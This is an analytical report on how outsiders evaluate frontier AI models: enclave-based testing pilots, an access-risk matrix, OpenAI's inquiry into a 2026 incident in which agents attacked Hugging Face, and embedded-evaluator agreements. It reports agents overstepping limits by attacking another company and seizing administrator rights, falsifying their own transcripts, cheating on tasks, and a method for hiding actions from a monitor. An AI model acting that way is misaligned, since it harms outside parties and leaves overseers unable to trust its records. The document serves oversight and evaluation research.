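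One objection to secrecy is that nobody can judge the quality of a test they cannot see. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about less sensitive tests. Accreditation would help exclude incompetent evaluators but would probably not have caught the errors in FrontierMath unless the accrediting body had checked individual problems.

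### How an enclave test works

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want to trust it. The company might read a customer's data, or run a different program and return false results.

To prevent the first, the chip creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Cloud staff who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

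To prevent the second, the chip produces a signed report on the software it is running, which is called attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The report contains hashes of the software, which are short strings that change if anyone alters a single character of it. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it, so the report covers the whole stack.

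A fingerprint is useful only if the customer knows what it should be. Ideally, the software's makers publish source code that anyone can compile into an identical file with the same fingerprint. The customer also sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

All this protects one customer from a cloud company, but an AI test has two parties with secrets from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the extra step with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger, and deletes both numbers. They check that an enclave is running exactly that program, and only then send it their balances.

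An AI test with OpenMined's PySyft software works in much the same way:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
3. Each party checks the signed report on the enclave's software.
4. If their code has to fit together, each party supplies a fake model or fake questions in the right format for the other to practise with.
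5. Each party sends its real material through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients. It then shuts down and erases the rest.

The code in step 6 may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes basic steps such as adding two arrays of numbers, which reveal nothing about a model's design, and excludes anything that could send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code isn't copying its questions, without knowing exactly what the code does.

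In the strictest version, only a total score leaves the enclave. Even a score could carry a hidden message, but a very short one. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, which can carry

log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits.

A 500-character question takes up about 4,000 bits without compression. At about 10 bits per run, a dishonest developer that received the scores would need about 400 runs to extract one question, and a dishonest evaluator would need 800 billion runs to extract a one-terabyte file of weights. Full answers can reveal far more than scores, so the parties should agree on the exact form of the results when they approve the code.

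### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined first tried the method across two organisations in 2024, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Both sides used stand-ins for their secrets, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. They used GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, in place of UK AISI's confidential tests.

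The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing, reading and approving the code, even though everyone was on the same call.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in an enclave, but not that either would trust the enclave with anything valuable. OpenMined concedes that it missed the "central milestone" of protecting real secrets. The pilot was also far from a frontier test, since even the largest version of GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the leading models are growing beyond trillions. The evaluator could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which did no harm because it was already public, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of a new model.

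On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let AVERI (a research institute that studies AI auditing) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute test a model whose weights really were secret.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) |
| Questions | Five public biology problems | Unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark; a private set on harmful content in Singapore |
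| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Who received the results | The researcher who started the test | The evaluators |

No model had ever processed the AILuminate prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The model's answers left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them themselves. Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. Trask and colleagues don't report the scores, so their account is evidence about the method rather than about Gemini's safety.

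The evaluators still had to trust Google in three ways. AVERI agreed in advance that it would not be able to inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

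Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, and vouched for the enclave meant to keep Google out. This arrangement gives an evaluator less protection against deliberate cheating by Google than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. It protects much better against accidents, since exposing the questions would probably take deliberate tampering. For stronger protection, the parties could use another company's cloud and an independent attestation service. The 2024 pilot used services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which had no stake in the test.

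An enclave also doesn't prove that the developer loaded the model it sells, because the evaluator can't see the weights. The enclave could publish a fingerprint of them, but the evaluator would need a trustworthy fingerprint of the commercial version to compare it with. A simpler check is to ask both versions some retired questions and look for large differences in the answers.

### Costs and failure points

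Running a model in an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort, so the first test between two organisations will be expensive even if the model is small. Later tests should cost less if the parties can reuse the approved code. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10,943,400 over two years to develop the software.

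The 2026 tests used one NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone, or at least 13 such processors. The enclave then has to cover a cluster of machines, and the timing of messages between them could reveal details of the model's design.

Attacks that infer secrets from timing or other physical traces have broken earlier enclaves. A bug in any layer of the software or a leak of the chip's secret numbers could also expose both sides' secrets. The code in the lowest layers is closed, so nobody outside the chip maker can inspect it. The method depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring against their customers.

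### Use by government testers

Singapore's institute is the only government tester known to have used an enclave to test a developer's secret model. UK AISI took part in the 2024 pilot, but if OpenMined is right that the 2026 tests were the first of their kind, neither UK AISI nor CAISI had tested a secret model this way before then.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a cooperative research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined on 27 March. CAISI planned to use PySyft in evaluations where the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and to use what it learned in developing voluntary standards. The announcement reports no completed test. It lists national security among the reasons for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity.

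An enclave in a commercial cloud would presumably still need government approval to handle classified questions. The method is easier to adopt for questions that are secret but unclassified. It would keep those questions out of the developer's files, but they would remain in the agency's files, where freedom-of-information law protects them poorly.

### RUSI's matrix and simpler measures

Many tests don't justify the cost of an enclave. The parties can start deciding which precautions a test needs by looking at the risks each kind of access creates. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set these out in an Access–Risk Matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They rate a risk as high when the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder.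 The table lists the high ratings, with a control they recommend for at least one of the risks in each row.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Ways round the safeguards | Time-limited access |
| Internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental leaks | An environment that allows no exports |
| Internals, to change | Tampering; removal of safeguards; harmful use; access that continues after the test | Retraining in an isolated environment |
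| System prompts and settings | None | The minimum access needed |
| Training data | Learning enough to build a similar model; accidental leaks | Approval for each person who needs the data |
| The developer's own test data and results | Accidental leaks | Secure handling environments |
| Connected tools and networks | Access that continues after the test | Logins that expire automatically |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins; access that continues after the test | Physical security keys |

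Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. But even an evaluator that sees only the model's answers could use them to train a copy, a risk that Hurel and colleagues rate as medium. Weights have also leaked by accident. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

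The ratings are judgments from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The project had support from Google and did not consider access by government regulators. Tampering is one of the main risks in the matrix, but the list of controls has no entry for it. An obvious precaution is to give the evaluator a separate copy of the model to retrain and delete that copy afterwards, so that no customer uses the altered version.

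The matrix also leaves out the evaluator's main worry, that the developer will read its questions. Some of the recommended controls would increase that risk. Hurel and colleagues advise the parties to log and review test sessions, and advise developers to examine patterns in the queries, but Bucknall and colleagues object to this kind of monitoring. As a compromise, the developer could record the number, length and timing of queries without storing their text. That would reveal most large-scale attempts to copy the model, but would miss a few well-chosen harmful questions.

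A room at the developer's office can serve as a simple environment that allows no exports. Evaluators leave their own phones and laptops outside and work on company devices without outside internet access or usable ports. They can study the model's internals but cannot carry away a terabyte of weights. They can still remember design ideas, so the room protects those less well than it protects the weights. The section on embedded evaluators covers OpenAI's rules for on-site evaluators.

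Testing on company devices shifts the risk to the evaluator, because whoever administers a laptop can usually read what is on it. An evaluator working this way should bring only questions it is willing to reveal to the company, or write new ones on site and not reuse them.

Access can also proceed in stages. An evaluator might test through an API for a week and get access to the model's internals only if the model appears to be underperforming on purpose. This limits how many people see the most sensitive material. But if the developer alone decides whether a result justifies the next stage, it can stop an investigation just as signs of a problem emerge. The contract should therefore define what triggers the next stage, such as a gap of more than 15 points between the model's scores on two versions of the same test.

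### What the contract still has to settle

An enclave's software can enforce an agreement, but the parties still have to negotiate it. Because each party must approve the code, each can block the test. A developer could reject a scoring program because it might leak the weights, but could also give that reason to avoid an embarrassing score. The contract can limit refusals to code that could expose a defined secret, set a deadline for objections, and name an outside engineer to settle disputes. It should also specify what happens if the party hosting the enclave switches it off partway through the test.

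PySyft lets the parties choose whether one or both of them receive the results, but it doesn't determine who owns the results or may publish them. Under contract terms like those OpenAI has published, an evaluator could run a secret test, receive the score, and still need the developer's written approval to release it. The developer has less reason to review the report after a scores-only test, because a single number is unlikely to reveal a trade secret. But it might still consider an unreleased model's score commercially sensitive, so the contract should state that the evaluator may publish the score.

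Releasing only scores would make some tests misleading. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the model's cheating. With only a total score, METR could have reported a figure without knowing that the model had cheated. FrontierMath's graders marked correct answers as wrong, an error that is hard to discover without reading the answers.

The evaluator can receive the full transcripts instead, as AVERI did with the model's answers. The developer then has to let an outsider question its model unobserved. That is a modest concession for a model already on sale, but a much larger one for an unreleased version without safeguards. The developer also cannot check the scoring, because it never sees the answers. The parties could limit how many answers leave the enclave, and let the developer inspect a sample if it disputes the score.

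Open-ended testing is harder to fit into an approved procedure, because the evaluator decides what to try next after seeing how the model responds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily communication with the testers during critical phases, and says that repeated testing found complex vulnerabilities. An enclave can allow some of this work. If the approved code accepts any prompt, the evaluator can keep writing new ones without getting approval again.

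Each new tool or change to the scoring code would need fresh approval. If an evaluator changed its code 40 times in a week, and each approval took people 27 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, the two sides would spend about 18 hours on approvals. For now, enclaves are better suited to a fixed set of valuable questions. Evaluators can explore more freely through an API or on site, using questions they don't mind the developer seeing.

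## The Hugging Face investigation: terms worked out during the inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. The two sides agreed terms on 29 July, the day the work began, and changed several of them over the next four weeks.

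*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms of the inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and was under contract to METR. The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to analyse the records.

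### Scope

METR had recently proposed that AI companies log their agents' misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six of the seven questions that OpenAI agreed to were very similar to questions in that proposal. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together.

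OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the attack. This was the question most likely to spread the blame beyond OpenAI, but it was reasonable to ask. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

The agreement left out three of METR's proposed questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The outsiders could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

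OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. It chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, but agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems afterwards. The cut-off also weakened the evidence from inside the period. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it and could have altered or deleted earlier messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, but had no transcripts from after 13 July to check.

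### Three visits

OpenAI and the investigators had planned one two-day visit, but this became three visits totaling six days, mainly because the first sets of records were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more, all selected by OpenAI | About 150,000 entries; all 1.2 million arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million entries |
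| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including nearly every agent that had used the board | All 1.2 million entries |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack unfolded, but not how many agents joined it or what the others were doing. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data. They also offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps clearly in their report. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time.

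During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the attack their transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only 3 of those to an agent in their transcripts. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 45%, but even at 45%, most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, put the share at roughly 30%, and offered a fuller set of transcripts. It could have disputed the sample instead, as a company that only wanted a favourable report might have done.

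For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators again sampled 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and linked another six to an agent.

The fuller set changed the findings as well as the margin of error. In it, the investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes they found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They would probably have missed the falsification if the inquiry had ended after two visits.

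The investigators were never able to test the internal research model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had since deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though it had run the other 5% or so of the agents. In one case it summarised an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that this was intentional, but they accept that they might not have noticed if the model had lied.

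Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, its tiny team and its use of a model involved in the attack. One wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, while another was glad to have more than the company's own account. Both are fair reactions to six days' work. The inquiry was short compared with the four months that Mother Jones reports OpenAI later agreed with another evaluator, Apollo Research.

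### Redactions and edits

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information. This power was narrower than the written approval requirement in one of the contract excerpts OpenAI had published, but it was still wide, because nearly everything the investigators saw was non-public.

The terms most clearly affected quotations. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. In at least one case they were too unsure of a passage's meaning to paraphrase it, so readers have only a summary of what the agent was reasoning about.

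OpenAI also redacted the investigators' reasons for lowering their estimate of missing data. Restarting an agent's workspace could erase some of the agent's recent record, and one calculation suggested that the investigators had lost 7.5% of the agents' activity this way. They think the real figure is 3–4%. Readers have to take the lower figure on trust, but the difference is too small to affect the main findings.

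A statement on the first page partly makes up for this. Both sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. If they had failed to agree about something important, the investigators could have used the statement to disclose that redaction. The published version mentions no such redaction. Other evaluators could usefully include a similar statement. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions.

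OpenAI received six drafts between 1 and 21 August and commented on them in four rounds. In response, the investigators corrected mistakes and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, although OpenAI wrote that their assessment had informed its analysis. The two reports appeared together on 26 August, at 91 and 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

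Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive conclusions. They praise OpenAI for bringing them in early, answering questions openly and supplying more data on request, and call the exercise an excellent precedent. But they say in a footnote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions.

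OpenAI therefore didn't need formal editorial control to influence the report's emphasis. The investigators had their own reason to accommodate the company, and no redaction clause would have removed that reason. They were honest to admit this, but outsiders can't tell how much it changed the report because the earlier drafts are not public. METR handled a similar problem better that spring by publishing two versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report. Here, a list of the changes made at OpenAI's suggestion would have let readers see the company's influence without revealing any secrets.

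### The dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted by AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood team. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

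The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the accusation. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. In September its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to the researcher to disappear. OpenAI fired them about a week later.

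The researchers deny the leak, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property and was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that "talking to METR was my job".

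OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with the three researchers raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders cited "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described, but did not explain what the breach was. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also found no more specific reason in OpenAI's account.

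Almost everything that would settle the dispute is still unproven. OpenAI has not published evidence of what information the three shared, if any, and neither of its public statements names METR as the recipient. The connection between Korbak's dismissal and METR comes from Korbak himself. The suspected leak may have been unrelated to the July inquiry, since the Journal describes it as being about model designs. The researchers, for their part, have not proved that OpenAI punished them for their views on safety. The disappearing messages don't help either side, because people use them both to hide leaks and as an ordinary security precaution, and once the messages are gone neither the company nor the researchers can show what was in them.

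The dispute could affect later inquiries, whoever is right. The METR and Redwood team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and relied on them to explain how the company had assembled the data. Wang has said she worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. In a letter, the three also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi that is critical of the company, quotes the letter. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's main recommendations.

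### What the parties could have settled in advance

The rules for preserving records did not depend on the details of this attack. A standing agreement could require the developer to copy all relevant logs within a day of discovering an incident, and to keep a continuous second copy that its agents cannot reach. It could not have listed every place to look, because the agents used part of a software download system as a message board, which nobody would have anticipated. It would instead have to cover any system the agents can write to. The agreement should also require the developer to keep the model and let investigators question it under supervision. OpenAI may have had good security reasons to lock its model away, but a supervised session on an isolated machine would address most of them.

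The completeness of the records depended partly on the developer's logging. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clues such as an agent checking the clock. If a developer records the time of every action and keeps a register of every agent it launches, outsiders can see immediately how much is missing. The parties could also agree that investigators choose the search terms, and that both sides test the results on a random sample before anyone draws conclusions. That test would have exposed the gap during the first visit instead of the second.

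Redaction rules are the easiest terms to write beforehand, because a review clause that lists the secrets, sets a deadline and names someone to settle disagreements suits an incident as well as a planned test. Letting the developer object to a particular passage and give a reason is better than setting a fixed limit on quotations, because nobody knows in advance how many passages a finding will need. Some secrets will belong to companies that nobody can identify until the attack happens. For example, the investigators left out several search terms because they named outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident.

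Staff need a written rule that answering an investigator's question through an agreed channel, and within the agreed scope, does not breach confidentiality. Anthropic has since told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, according to The Wall Street Journal. If the channel keeps a record, employees accused of leaking can show what they said, and the company can prove a real leak. But employees may be less frank if their managers can read the record, so an outside lawyer could hold it and open it only in a dispute. The rule should not protect someone who passed secrets to other people.

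The right questions, dates and number of days depend on what happened, so a prior agreement can only set defaults and a way to change them. METR's general list provided six of the seven questions, which suggests that the defaults can be quite good. Investigators could also have the right to request an extension when the evidence leads outside the original scope. The developer would have to reply within two days, and the investigators could publish any refusal. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have declined to open the records from after 13 July, but it would have had to give its reasons during the inquiry.

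Wijk and colleagues admitted that they worried about discouraging the next invitation, because every inquiry of this kind depends on one. A standing agreement could also reduce that worry. If a developer had already promised to admit investigators after any incident above a stated threshold, such as a break-in at another company, investigators could not lose access to the next one by writing a harsh report. A harsh report might still make other developers less willing to sign.

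## Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, September to December 2026

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, with access close to that of its own staff. By mid-November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four embedded evaluators, on narrower terms than it had promised. Anthropic has disclosed less about its terms, but it seems to have given METR more access than OpenAI has.

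### The September pledges

Anthropic made its pledge first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September, according to thezvi. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Both companies also made promises about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters, OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase clearly covers the evidence behind a finding, so a developer might let an evaluator write that a safeguard is weak but remove every fact that shows it.

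Employee-like access is also hard to grant. Employees can read internal code and ask colleagues questions, but they have normally agreed not to publish what they learn. Evaluators want the same access while remaining free to publish. No standard contract existed for this arrangement, so the two sides had to write one.

OpenAI set out its own position on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document lists four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles to govern their work. The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, and says that such a claim should state its assumptions and limits. It defines a safety case as an argument, built from these claims, that the company is adequately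 managing the risks of some activity.

One of the four areas is assessing safety cases, from training to public release. OpenAI wanted outsiders to ask whether the evidence is sound, whether training rewards deception, and whether its own teams followed the conditions set in a safety case. In another area, assessors would use grey-box access to try to defeat the company's safeguards.

As for the principles, Reuters reports that OpenAI wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before a test starts, and to be open about methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their own findings, but the developer could protect sensitive information. Constantin adds that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. That time is sensible when the finding is a security hole, but less so when a team ignored its own rules, because there is nothing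 to patch and delaying publication would only put off embarrassment. A contract could limit the delay to findings that would help an attacker.

In September, the evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, they asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. That protection would be hard to enforce, because a developer that dislikes a report can retaliate without suing, by choosing a different evaluator next time.

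The White House accord of 29 September lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how to carry it out, so the terms were still left to private bargaining.

### Bargaining over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. One person said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

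The companies were worried that evaluators would learn trade secrets and take them to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organisations, it could prevent studies like METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR worked with four developers at once on that report, and its findings about AI companies in general depended on seeing inside several of them. A ban that applied only to individual researchers would protect the secrets nearly as well, provided the evaluator kept its teams separate.

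Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

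The sources were anonymous and may have had an interest in pressuring the companies, but neither reply directly contradicts them. Anthropic denied only a claim about "all" of its discussions, and a company could give up approval of the full text while keeping control over the passages that matter most. Reuters also saw a contract, with wording of the kind both companies use, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

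Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that developers could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. OpenAI and Anthropic also have reason to be careful with bad news because they are seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars in possible stock market listings.

METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile completed a small embedded evaluation at OpenAI, separate from the Hugging Face inquiry. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises.

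OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. In the overlapping Hugging Face inquiry, investigators from the same two groups had a way to reveal an important redaction. OpenAI evidently had no uniform policy that summer on whether evaluators could disclose redactions.

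There was good reason to publish less about the monitoring system, because the researchers had found a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and a full description might have helped someone repeat it. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A right to retest before the summary came out would have let them tell readers whether the fixes worked.

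### OpenAI's protocols

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups the rules under six headings. The assessors' own announcements show how several of the rules work. The fullest account of any of the four agreements is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave.

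| OpenAI's heading | What OpenAI and its assessors have described |
|---|---|
| Scoping and iteration | The two sides agree on scope and access at the start. Transluce may ask for more access later, and OpenAI decides. |
| A secure, on-site environment | Transluce's staff work at OpenAI on devices and infrastructure that the company provides. |
| Oversight and dispute resolution | Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. |
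| Employee discussions and attestation | Apollo may talk to approved employees, and may suggest others. It needs confirmation before it publishes what they say. |
| Conflict disclosures and cool-off periods | OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest. |
| Publication and responsible disclosure periods | OpenAI reads Transluce's report before release and may ask for redactions. |

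A cooling-off period that kept assessors from moving straight to a competitor would protect OpenAI's secrets and address the worry that Reuters reported in October. An assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI soon has a reason to be lenient, so a ban on moving straight there would protect readers. Both bans are reasonable if they are short, but a long ban on joining competitors would make the work unattractive to specialists, who have few possible employers.

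Transluce may use some of its own tools and evaluations on OpenAI's models, and will presumably run them on infrastructure that OpenAI controls. The terms Transluce has published don't cover whether OpenAI may keep those materials or train on them.

OpenAI says it developed the protocols with input from the assessors. It also says the work supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is easy to satisfy because it specifies no method. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's post cited the accord but not Altman's pledge, which had promised much more.

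California sued OpenAI the same week as the agreements, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its systems, ITPro reports. OpenAI therefore benefits from showing that outsiders are checking its work, but it also has a reason to worry about what they put in writing, because California may try to obtain their reports for the lawsuit.

### Four agreements on different terms

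The table compares the agreements. Some of OpenAI's descriptions of the work come from thezvi, who quotes them at length.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
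| Length | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Models and data | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals |
| Who approves the assessor's staff | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI | Not reported |
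| Payment | Not reported | None, under METR's usual policy | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Not reported |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| What the assessor may publish | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Its findings, after redaction | One report, with results on released models only | What it learns as the work proceeds |
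| Appeal | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board's safety committee | OpenAI's general dispute procedure |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A rollout is the record of one attempt.)

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves individual team members in many cases, so the gaps in the fourth row don't mean that the other three could send whomever they liked. The magazine, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that the company can dictate different terms to each assessor. Access does need to vary with the subject, since a group that studies training runs has to see checkpoints, while one that reviews test design may not. But it is harder to see why the right to publish or to appeal should vary too.

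Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six, who will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on training meant to stop models from scheming. It will now test four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations do not bring it out;
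- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are safety claims in the sense of OpenAI's September document, and the third shows how much the choice of records matters. Suppose models have attempted subversion k times, and Apollo receives a random share c of the records of internal use. If it recognises every attempt it reads, the chance that it sees none is about

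(1 − c)^k.

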